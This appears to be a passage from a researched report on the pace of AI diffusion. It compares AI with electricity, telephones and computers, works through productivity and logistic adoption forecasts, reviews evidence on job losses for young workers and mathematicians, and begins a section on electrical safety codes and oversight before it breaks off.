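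Narayanan and Kapoor could say that AI spreads quickly where there is little to reorganise and slowly everywhere else. Based on Patel's argument, the reason may instead be that AI is much better at writing code than at most other jobs. AI companies have little to reorganise and also write a lot of code, so we can't tell from their experience which matters more.

Changes over time give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because much better models did not quickly lead people to use them for much more of their work. METR's time horizon grew about 27-fold in 20 months, but the hours each weekly user in the United States spent working with AI rose by only 11% in a little under two years. However, the survey would miss an important change, because an agent that works overnight on its own adds nothing to the hours its user reports.

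### What would settle the disagreement

Better benchmark scores can't decide between these views, because both sides expect them. The two views do predict different things about how organisations change:

| What to watch | If organisations set the pace | If AI can do the reorganising |
|---|---|---|
| Working time saved after a much better model appears | Rises gradually as people learn and firms change | Jumps within months, with little training |
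| Small firms compared with large ones | Large firms stay well ahead | Small firms catch up |
| Staff that AI companies send to help customers | Grow in line with the number of customers | Fall for each new customer |
| Dangerous work where AI is already more accurate than people | Old methods last for many years | Old methods disappear soon after the evidence is clear |

For now, the third of these favours the first view. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to help them use its models. This might change as the models improve. The number of these engineers per customer would give an early sign, but AI companies don't publish it.

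Working time saved is the most direct test, but it needs better data than workers' own estimates. Researchers could instead compare output at similar firms that get access to a new model at different times. If firms that change nothing else gain nearly as much as those that retrain staff and rearrange work, AI is doing much of the installing itself. If only the firms that retrain and rearrange gain, AI resembles the electric motor in the cotton mills.

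New firms could also speed up diffusion, even if established firms don't change. Almost every cotton mill that opened after 1915 used electricity from the start. If companies founded since 2022 quickly took large shares of accounting, advertising or customer service, Newman and Amodei would have a strong case. New firms would find this harder in banking, medicine and electricity supply, where they need licences and often a lot of capital.

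Some proposed warning signs concern what AI can do more than how widely it has spread. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments should reconsider slow forecasts when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI has not passed the first test, since METR's 27 hours, at a 50% success rate, is a little over three working days. Passing both would make the AI Futures Project's scenario much more likely. It wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how companies adopt AI, though they acknowledge it would make them more likely to be wrong.

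They did make one prediction about ability that is now close to being tested. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), for the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points a year earlier. The prediction will have failed if AI systems take a clear, lasting lead over such teams.

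## What dates does the historical record give for AI?

Forecasts based on past technologies put AI's spread anywhere from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A logistic curve fitted to Microsoft's worldwide figures reaches 90% of its ceiling around 2040. The same method applied to American survey answers gives a date between 2027 and 2030. Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity have mostly borrowed numbers from electricity, computers and mobile phones rather than fitting curves to AI's own short history.

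### Borrowing the size of an earlier boom

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, made the simplest forecast of this kind. They assumed that AI would speed up growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work) by as much as an earlier technology had:

| Wave | Growth before | Growth during | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% a year, 1899–1913 | 3.1% a year, 1921–32 | 1.3 points |
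| Computers and the internet in the US | 1.4% a year, 1984–95 | 2.2% a year, 1996–2007 | 0.8 points |

By this reasoning, AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour for a decade, leaving output per hour 8 to 14% higher than without AI. For comparison, Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5% a year. They expected the boost to end once the whole economy had adopted AI, as the boosts from both earlier waves did.

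One estimate bases the timing of AI's productivity gains on electricity, which raised productivity about thirty years after its invention. It counts from the 1990s, when researchers turned to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following written rules. That puts the gains in the mid-2020s. Counting thirty years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2052.

The size of the boost is also uncertain, because the calculation attributes the whole acceleration to one technology. Estimates of electricity's share of American factory productivity growth in the 1920s range from a quarter to a half. If electricity caused a similar share of Europe's acceleration, the boost would be 0.3 to 0.7 points instead of 1.3.

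Their second method came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and multiplies four estimates:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They assume that AI could help with 60% of the economy's tasks, by value, and that using it would be worth the cost for half of those within ten years. They also assume that it would cut the labour costs of those tasks by 40%, and that labour makes up 57% of the value of the work. Acemoglu had put lower values into the same formula and got 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's own range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points, so the formula alone does little to narrow the estimate.

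The second number, 0.50, is the adoption path and comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. At the costs of the time, using AI paid off for 23% of the tasks it could do. That share would rise to about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they fell by half each year.

Costs have since fallen even faster. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the price of AI models of a given quality fell by about 80% in two years, or 55% a year. Using 0.80 instead of 0.50 in the formula gives 1.09 points a year.

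Use has grown more slowly than costs have fallen. The formula implies that AI will help with 30% of all tasks by 2034 (0.60 × 0.50). In the second quarter of 2026, American workers reported using it in 6.3% of their hours. The share of working time they thought it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in 21 months. If they spent all the saved time on more work, this increase would add about 0.3 points a year to output per hour, well below 0.8 points. The comparison is rough because the survey figures are workers' own guesses.

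### Borrowing the adoption path

Economists at the OECD have made fuller use of past adoption curves. Their method, which also builds on Acemoglu's, multiplies three numbers:

gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in the share of firms using AI

They set the gain per task at 30%, the average of the three most precise estimates from experiments with AI tools. The second number depends on a country's industries, ranging from 20% in India to 40% in Luxembourg. With extra software built around the models, the range is just over 30% to 60%.

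Electricity had reached 23% of American firms ten years after its "user-friendly breakthrough", and computers and the internet had reached 40% ten years after theirs. The figure for mobile phones is 60%, but it counts people because there is no data for firms.

Suppose AI can raise productivity by 30% on half of a country's tasks, and 6% of its firms use it now. If 40% use it in ten years, the gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34 = 5.1%, or about 0.5 points of TFP growth a year. The gain would be about 0.26 points a year if adoption followed electricity's path, and about three times that, 0.81 points, if it followed the mobile phone's.

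Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, applied the method to the United States. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended it to seven rich countries, and the 2026 paper covers the OECD and the G20:

| Forecast | Adoption paths | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, United States | electricity; computers and internet | 0.4–0.9 points of labour productivity |
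| 2025, United States and United Kingdom | the same, plus mobile phones | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity |
| 2025, Italy and Japan | the same, plus mobile phones | 0.2–0.8 points of labour productivity |
| 2026, OECD and G20 | computers and internet | 0.1–0.95 points of real income per person |

Adding the mobile phone probably explains most of the rise in the top American figure from 0.9 to 1.3, since 60% is one and a half times 40%. In the 2026 paper, the gains are about 50% larger than those in the table if AI follows the mobile phone's path, and about 40% smaller if it follows electricity's.

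The adoption paths taken from earlier technologies depend on the year chosen as the start. Electric motors supplied only 5% of American factory horsepower seventeen years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened, so the ten years in which electricity reached 23% must have begun much later than the station's opening.

Filippucci and colleagues also assume that AI adoption follows the same curve in every country, only earlier or later. By 2034 they expect 30 to 60% of firms to use AI in leading countries such as Ireland, South Korea and the United States, and 2 to 10% in Mexico and Colombia. Under this assumption, Mexico eventually reaches the same level of use as Ireland. But Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries have historically used each technology less, as well as getting it later. If AI follows that pattern, the long-run forecasts for late starters are too high.

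The forecast's starting points are uncertain for some large countries. The OECD economists' statistical model implies that 0.04% of Indian firms use AI in their main business. Other surveys suggest that Indian firms use AI more than American ones, which would make the figure about 9.3%, more than 200 times as high. The economists ran the forecast with both figures.

The closest official American measure of actual adoption is the Census Bureau's share of firms using AI to produce goods and services, which was 9.9% in September 2025, according to Santander's *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence*. In both the EU and the United States, the share of firms using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if this growth continued along an S-shaped curve, about 60% of firms would use AI in ten years, similar to the path of mobile phones.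 They still based their main case on computers and the internet, because using AI in a firm's core work still requires spending on data, skills and reorganisation.

Their measure is also much narrower than the usual one. In 2024 about 14% of European firms used AI at all, but only 3% used it intensively in their main business. The OECD (2026) figure of 20.2% of firms in 2025 therefore can't be used to tell whether AI is ahead of or behind the internet's path.

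Forecasts based on earlier technologies have already proved much too slow for individuals' use of AI. Epoch AI extended the trend across earlier household technologies and projected that it would take 10.5 years for 30% of Americans to adopt ChatGPT. It estimates that 30% were using it weekly after about two and a half years.

### A projection worked through

We can also fit a curve to figures for AI use. Microsoft estimated that 15.1% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025 and 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are 13.5 months (1.125 years) apart.

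The ceiling, K, has to be assumed. One reasonable choice is 75%, about the share of the world's population that uses the internet today. Another is 95%, which assumes that nearly everyone gets online and uses AI.

On a logistic curve, ln(Y / (K − Y)) rises by the same amount, b, every year. With K at 75%:

- first half of 2025: ln(15.1 / 59.9) = −1.378
- second quarter of 2026: ln(18.8 / 56.2) = −1.095
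- b = (1.378 − 1.095) / 1.125 = 0.251 a year

AI use reaches half its ceiling when the logarithm is zero, after another 1.095 / 0.251 = 4.4 years, in the autumn of 2030. It reaches 90% of its ceiling when the logarithm is 2.197, after (1.095 + 2.197) / 0.251 = 13.1 years, in 2039. If the ceiling K is 95%, b is 0.237 and the dates are 2032 and 2041.

The same steps work for the United States, using either Microsoft's estimates (26.3% and 33.0% over the same period) or the survey by Bick and colleagues (45% in August 2024 and 62% in May 2026):

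| Data | Half of a 75% ceiling | 90% of a 75% ceiling | Half of a 95% ceiling | 90% of a 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, Microsoft | 2030 | 2039 | 2032 | 2041 |
| United States, Microsoft | 2027 | 2033 | 2028 | 2036 |
| United States, survey | 2024 | 2027 | 2024 | 2030 |

With either ceiling, the 90% dates in the top and bottom rows are about 12 years apart. The middle row shows that roughly half of this gap arises because the United States is ahead of the world. The rest arises because the survey and Microsoft give different figures for how many Americans use AI, which has nothing to do with how fast AI spreads.

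### Why early figures fix the dates so poorly

**The ceiling is a guess.** Suppose AI use will stop at 40% of working-age people. A curve with that ceiling passes through Microsoft's two worldwide figures as exactly as the others do, and it reaches 90% of its ceiling in 2033. For the second quarter of 2027 the curves predict:

- 22.2% with a ceiling of 40%
- 22.6% with a ceiling of 75%
- 22.6% with a ceiling of 95%

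Another year of data would barely help us choose between the ceilings, because Microsoft's estimates could easily be off by more than 0.4 points. Even in 2030, the projections for the two higher ceilings would differ by only about one point.

The ceiling can also move. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a group of related technologies, each growing along a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as its neighbours develop. A technology can level off for years and then start growing again because something it depends on has improved. AI use might level off in a country where half the people are offline, then rise again when phones or data get cheaper.

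**A growth rate estimated from only two data points is imprecise.** If Microsoft's figure for early 2025 were one percentage point too low, the projected date for worldwide use to reach 90% of a 75% ceiling would move from 2039 to 2044. If it were one percentage point too high, the date would be 2036. Anthropic had the same problem when it estimated how long use of Claude would take to even out across American states. Its estimate roughly doubled within two months.

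Growth in worldwide use sped up and then held steady, at 0.20, 0.33 and 0.33 points a month. The total gains were 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0 points, and the last is smaller only because it covers less time. Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures, so the middles of the periods are six, four and a half, and three months apart. A curve fitted only to the first two figures reaches 90% of a 75% ceiling in 2043, and one fitted only to the last two reaches it in 2037.

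Headlines can mislead in the same way. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) covered a quarter in which the American share rose by 1.7 points, while the country's rank stayed at 21st.

Use per person can change a great deal while the number of users keeps following the same growth curve. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have grown up to twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT users with a paid subscription fell slightly, from 5.5% to 4.6%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have it. OpenAI can observe this directly, but its data cover only individual plans, not company accounts.

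### Would the method have worked before?

We can test it on the technologies whose later history we know. The table uses two early figures for each, assumes a ceiling of 100% of American homes, and compares the predicted date for 90% with the real one:

| Technology | Early figures | Predicted date for 90% | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3% in 1899, 35% in 1920 | 1941 | late 1940s |
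| Telephone | 35% in 1920, 42% in 1929 | about 2010 | 1970 |
| Internet | 19% in 1997, 50% in 2001 | about 2008 | about 2021 |

The method did worst on the telephone, where its predicted date was forty years too late. A logistic curve cannot fit the fall in telephone ownership during the Depression, or growth after the war that was much faster than in the 1920s. The predictions for electricity and the internet were too early because the last homes were the hardest to reach.

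The worldwide fit for AI rests on weaker data than the other three fits. Those used figures four to 21 years apart, for technologies that had already reached at least a third of homes. The AI dates, 2039 and 2041, come from figures about a year apart, when fewer than one person in five used AI. An error of ten years in either direction would not be surprising.

AI could also suffer a collapse like the telephone's. Roman and Bertolotti combined their model of related technologies with one of supply, demand and investment, and found that very high investment can produce irregular booms and busts. The combined model is theoretical, so it gives no date or probability for a bust. But the companies building data centres will need to borrow, and a loss of confidence among lenders could interrupt AI's growth as the Depression interrupted the telephone's.

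### Three dates that people confuse

We could say AI has spread when most people have tried it, when most firms rely on it, or when it has visibly raised productivity, and these dates could be decades apart.

Most Americans under 65 have already tried AI. For the world, curves fitted to Microsoft's figures reach 50% of working-age people in 2032 or 2033, whether use is assumed to level off at 75% or 95%. Half of them will probably have tried AI before then, because Microsoft seems to undercount and its figures leave out anyone who tried AI once and gave up.

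For firms, the date depends on what counts as relying on AI. The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI for anything rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, and a logistic curve through those figures passes 50% in about 2028. Epoch AI fitted a curve to data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards, and projected that 80% of American businesses would be paying for AI by 2028. Epoch AI warned that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters. The executives in Stanford's survey expected only a net 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years.

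Relying on AI means more than paying for a few chatbot subscriptions, so the OECD economists' measure of intensive use in a firm's main business is a closer match. By that measure, even the leading countries pass 50% by 2034 only if AI spreads the way mobile phones did. If it spreads the way computers and the internet did, most firms will not rely on AI until the second half of the 2030s or later.

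Productivity gains are even harder to date. American factory productivity took off 37 years after Pearl Street, and American business productivity about 15 years after IBM's first personal computer. The same lags after ChatGPT's release would put AI's productivity takeoff in 2059 or 2037. Factory productivity also took off around the time motors reached half of factory horsepower. If AI's takeoff came at a similar level of adoption, it would again fall in the second half of the 2030s.

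A rise in productivity takes several more years to show up in the statistics, because growth varies from year to year for many reasons and most of the forecasts above are for less than one percentage point. Five years into the computer boom, economists still could not tell whether it would last. If AI began to add half a point a year in 2027, economists might still be arguing about it in the early 2030s.

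The three dates could come in a different order. Large firms employ a big share of workers and adopt AI sooner, so productivity could rise before most firms rely on AI.

### What a jump in capability would do

These methods assume that AI stays roughly the same product while it spreads. The OECD economists' estimates of which tasks AI can help with are based on what language models could do in 2023, and they leave out robots. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete has grown about 27-fold since March 2025. If better models raised the share of tasks AI can help with from 50% to 80%, and the gain per task from 30% to 60%, the ten-year gain in the example above would rise from 5.1% to 16.3% with the same number of firms adopting AI.

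A jump in AI's usefulness should also speed up its adoption, since Griliches found that farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. South Korea may already be an example. AI use jumped there after the release of a model with much better Korean, though that was probably only part of the cause. With a ceiling of 75%, the rise in use from 25.9% to 40.6% gives a growth rate, b, of 0.72, nearly three times the world's. If the world's b doubled, AI use would reach 90% of that ceiling by the end of 2032 instead of in 2039.

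Counts of users could also stop measuring anything important, because one person who directs a hundred agents counts as one user. If agents could do most of a company's work, the share of its staff using AI might stay flat or even fall while its output grew several times over.

The forecasts would then miss the size of the gains and how long they last. The estimates borrowed from electricity and computers describe a boost to growth that fades once everyone has the technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this to the light bulb, which left output per hour permanently higher but did not keep raising it. They contrast it with inventions that raise growth for longer, such as the dynamo and the microscope. A microscope helps researchers make further discoveries. Aghion and Bunel left this possibility out of their numbers, noting that AI could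 raise growth permanently if it helps produce new ideas, but that they could not estimate by how much.

Microsoft's next few reports will give an early sign of whether AI's adoption curve has changed. If it has not, about 22.6% of the world's working-age people should be using AI in the second quarter of 2027. If b has doubled, the figure should be nearly 27%.

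## How disruptive is fast or uneven diffusion for workers?

How fast a technology replaces work largely determines who is harmed. Over decades, employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who retire, and young people can choose other work, but if the change takes only a few years, people lose jobs they have spent half a career learning.

Suppose 90% of the jobs in an occupation disappear at a steady rate. Careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across all ages, so 2.5% of the original workforce retires each year. Even if employers stop hiring completely, some people have to leave early:

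| Years until 90% of the jobs are gone | Workers who retire in that time | Workers who lose their jobs before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 65% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 77.5% |

People also leave jobs for other reasons, so the figures in the last column would be lower in practice, especially in occupations with high turnover. But even in the slowest case, young people miss out on jobs they might have wanted and have to find other work.

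### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Nearly all operators were young, white and American-born. AT&T took almost six decades to automate every local exchange, but the change was abrupt in smaller cities, where the company usually switched all customers to dial telephones at once.

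Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the different dates of these conversions to measure their effects. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 converted by 1940. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. In simplified form, their equation for young women in each city and census year is:

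share in work = β × (1 if the city has converted, 0 if not) + city effect + year effect + controls

The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them. β is the change that came with dial service. It would be misleading if AT&T had automated mainly where workers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities beforehand, and controlling for each city's expected job growth did not change the results.

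After a city converted to dial telephones, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Operator jobs made up about 2% of young women's employment at any one time. Because turnover was high, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that as many as 10 to 15% of some age groups may have lost a chance at an entry-level job.

Yet the share of young women in work hardly changed. The estimated change was +0.03 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly −0.8 to +0.9. Conversions removed operator jobs held by 0.66% of all young women, a loss just inside that range, so we can't quite rule out that none of them found other work. Among young women with jobs, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. The new jobs were in occupations that paid about 1% less on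 average, and nearly 2% less for women under 21.

Women who were already operators did worse. To follow them from one census to the next, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find women who had changed their names on marriage, which they did with family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch. They then compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that did and did not convert. Ten years later, the effects of a conversion were:

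| Age before the conversion | Less likely to be an operator | Less likely to be working at all |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 5 points | 3 to 4 points |
| 21–25 | 7 to 8 points | about 3 points |
| 26 and over | 12 to 14 points | about 7 points |

The employment effects for the two younger groups are imprecise and could be close to zero. Operators who were still working ten years later were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than before. According to a 1933 US Labor Department report, of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere. But many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

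Younger women adjusted partly because other employers found new work for them. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Losses were larger in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when there were fewer such openings.

AI could make it harder for young people to find other work when one kind of job disappears. Automatic switching replaced telephone operators but not typists or secretaries. AI can help with many kinds of office work, so a young person who can't find a job in customer service may find that clerical employers are hiring less too.

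### Electric motors and factory wages

Electric motors changed the work inside factories more often than they eliminated whole occupations. In the cotton mills that Damron followed, electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men by about 4.5% and the best-paid women by about 3.5%, but did not raise the wages of the lowest-paid workers. The number of employees did not change significantly. A likely reason for the unequal gains is that the new layouts reduced the need for people to carry materials, a job that accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

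Outside textiles, electrified factories paid 16% more on average but produced over 30% more per worker, so workers' share of output was about 4% lower. These figures compare different factories, so they may partly reflect better management. When Damron followed 1,140 of the factories from 1915 to 1920, the effects on pay and output were smaller and the fall in workers' share was no longer statistically significant.

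There is evidence that cheap electricity also eliminated jobs during the Depression. Morin, in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, studied 630 concrete plants that were open in both 1929 and 1935. A local boom could raise both the price of electricity and the demand for concrete, so simply comparing plants with cheap and expensive power would be misleading. Morin instead used differences in how states generated power. Hydroelectric stations already captured about 90% of the energy in falling water, while coal stations captured only about 25% of the energy in coal and were still improving. As a result, electricity prices fell faster in states that relied on coal. Concrete is too heavy to ship far, so plants could not move away from their customers to get cheaper power.

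Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants installed more motor power per worker, produced more per worker and cut their prices. But customers did not buy noticeably more concrete, so the plants needed fewer workers. Morin attributes about 15% of the fall in employment at these plants to cheaper electricity.

The job losses were concentrated in counties where the Depression was deepest. In the less affected half of counties, Morin found no statistically significant effect on employment. Morin suggests that plants used the slump to replace workers with machines, and treats the average effect as an upper limit for normal times. Concrete is a small industry, and the method depends heavily on California, the largest state with hydroelectric power. Still, the result is a reason to worry about a technology that spreads quickly during a recession, when other employers aren't hiring and customers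 won't buy more even at lower prices.

Refrigerators had a similar effect on the ice trade. Haustein (2025) found in *Melting Opportunities* that their spread made people about 11 percentage points more likely to leave ice retailing.

### The new jobs spread slowly

Workers who lose jobs to a technology may hope to find new jobs that it creates, but those jobs usually start in a few places. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,286 technologies, such as cloud computing and machine learning, from phrases that first appeared in patents after 1970. It found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of them.

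Of the technologies that company executives discussed most with investors, 56% came from two areas of the United States, Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington. Jobs involving these technologies then spread slowly to other places. A measure of how unevenly the jobs were distributed fell by 18.5% in the first ten years. At that pace, the unevenness would take about 54 years to disappear, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the decade of job advertisements it is based on.

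The jobs also opened up to people with less education, but even more slowly. In a technology's first year, 57.1% of the jobs required a college degree, which only 30.3% of American survey respondents had in 2015. The share requiring a degree fell by 0.23 percentage points a year, so it would still be about 50% after 30 years. Jobs that involved using a technology spread to new places fairly quickly, while research, development and production stayed where they had started. The places that developed a technology kept a disproportionate share of its high-skill jobs for about four decades.

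Job advertisements don't show who was hired or which jobs the technology destroyed, as Kalyani and colleagues acknowledge. Advertisers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it, which could make it look more concentrated than it is. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for customer service workers in small towns, because AI can take over their work anywhere with an internet connection, while the well-paid jobs it creates may be in San Francisco.

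### AI and jobs so far

AI has not caused widespread job losses in the United States, but young people's employment has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most. The best evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. They call this "exposure" to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment changed as follows:

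| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is at 89% of its 2022 level. If it had grown as fast as in other occupations, it would be at 110%, so the actual level is 19% lower (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

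This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Dismissals and moves to other jobs contributed only a little. Occupations shrink the same way in the slow cases in the first table above. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. Pay changed little.

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One alternative explanation is that technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back after interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

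Other objections are harder to answer. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar levels of education. Graduate jobs may have weakened for some other reason, or AI may affect them most because it is good at what universities teach. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

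A Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that using chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. This finding and the American one may both be right. A firm that hires fewer graduates doesn't change the pay or hours of the people it already employs, and the Danish records end before much of the American gap opened.

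In mid-2026, American workers estimated that AI saved them only 2.2% of their working time, which seems too little to explain a 19% gap. But employers might stop hiring juniors because of what they expect AI to do in a few years, and the savings may be much larger in the most exposed jobs. AI has probably caused some of the gap, but nobody has yet shown how much.

Older operators suffered the lasting losses from dial telephones, while the next generation found other work. So far, AI seems instead to have reduced openings for young people, while experienced workers have kept their jobs. We can't yet tell whether today's young people will do as well as the young women of the 1920s, because payroll records don't cover people who are still looking for work. Entry-level jobs in fields such as software also train future experienced staff, which switchboard jobs rarely did. If firms stop hiring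 beginners, they could run short of experienced people in ten years unless AI can do that work too.

### Academic mathematics

AI reached academic mathematics within months. A mathematician needs no new building or equipment to use it, and a computer can check a formal proof. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, October 2026) says that language models can produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician.

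Even Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, misjudged the pace of AI progress. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young Mathematicians Disheartened") reports that he estimated people and AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis together around 2050. About a month later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof made with Claude in about six weeks. A doctorate takes about five years, so many of today's doctoral students chose the field before ChatGPT existed.

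*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It was planned as a small survey within MIT's mathematics department, but it spread, and 268 people at nearly 60 institutions replied. Almost all answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

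Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that almost 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Over three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation, and 76.3% expected it to become harder to get an academic post. More than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy using it, but more than 60% paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

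The survey probably overstates the alarm, because worried people had more reason to answer it and share it. It asked whether respondents' chance of staying had gone up or down, but not by how much, so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. It also measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than resignations. Universities employ mathematicians partly to teach, so AI proving more theorems need not reduce the number of posts.

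AI can still upset careers by making it harder to tell who deserves a post. Hiring committees rely heavily on published papers, which are poor evidence of a candidate's ability if AI could have written them. Etingof and Gerovitch propose giving more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations. Students who have spent years building a publication list would then find that it counts for less, even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

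### Displacement and lost growth

When a technology spreads fast, some workers lose their jobs before they can adjust. Slower diffusion lets more people keep their jobs, but they miss the higher pay that productivity growth can bring, and that loss is harder to notice than a layoff.

Two hypothetical towns each have 100 workers who earn $50,000 a year. AI raises pay by 0.26% a year in the slow town and 0.81% a year in the fast town. These rates are the productivity gains from the earlier example of the OECD economists' method, for AI that spreads like electricity and like mobile phones, respectively. Over ten years, a worker gets about $7,200 in extra pay from AI in the slow town and about $22,800 in the fast town. But if five workers in the fast town lose their jobs at the start and earn 30% less for the whole decade, each loses $150,000.

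The fast town is still better off in total by about $700,000. The five workers who lost their jobs are each about $157,000 behind their counterparts in the slow town, while the other 95 are each $15,600 ahead. If ten workers had lost their jobs instead of five, the fast town would be worse off overall. The example assumes that pay rises as fast as productivity, which was not true for the lowest-paid mill workers, and the 30% loss is only an illustration. But it shows why average income is a poor guide to disruption, and why the fast town could afford to compensate the people who lose their jobs.

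Slow adoption of AI at home doesn't protect workers whose customers are abroad. A call centre in a country that uses little AI can lose its contracts when a foreign client automates its customer service. Its staff would then lose their jobs in a place where AI had created few new ones.

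## How does uneven access affect safety oversight?

American insurers, engineers and electricity companies agreed on common safety rules for wiring in 1897, when fewer than one home in thirty had electricity. While few people use a technology, it harms few people, which gives inspectors time to learn. The strongest AI models also belong to very few companies, but outside inspectors can examine them only if those companies agree.

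### Fires and the first electrical code

Around 1881, insurers of New England textile mills counted 23 electrical fires within six months in 65 mills that had installed electric lights. The insurers had to pay for the damage, so they began writing rules for wiring and sending inspectors to check it.

In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a small insurer-funded laboratory in the city to test which wires and fittings caught fire. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical products. By 1895 the United States had five competing electrical codes, and wiring that satisfied an inspector in one city could fail in another. Representatives of different groups met in New York in 1896, sent a draft to about 1,200 reviewers and published the first National Electrical Code in 1897.

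The electrical code was voluntary, but cities wrote it into law, and insurers could refuse to cover a building that broke it or charge more. By the time half of American homes had electricity, in the 1920s, electricians had followed common rules for a quarter of a century.

Limited early use of electricity did not reveal every danger. Many early customers were insured businesses, so insurers counted the fires, but nobody could learn much about the danger of hairdryers in bathrooms until millions of homes had both. The electrical code began requiring the breakers that prevent many electrocutions only around 1970.

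Merrill could also buy the same lamp as any customer and test it until it burned, but nobody outside an AI company can do that with a model the company has not released.

### Testing models that outsiders can't buy

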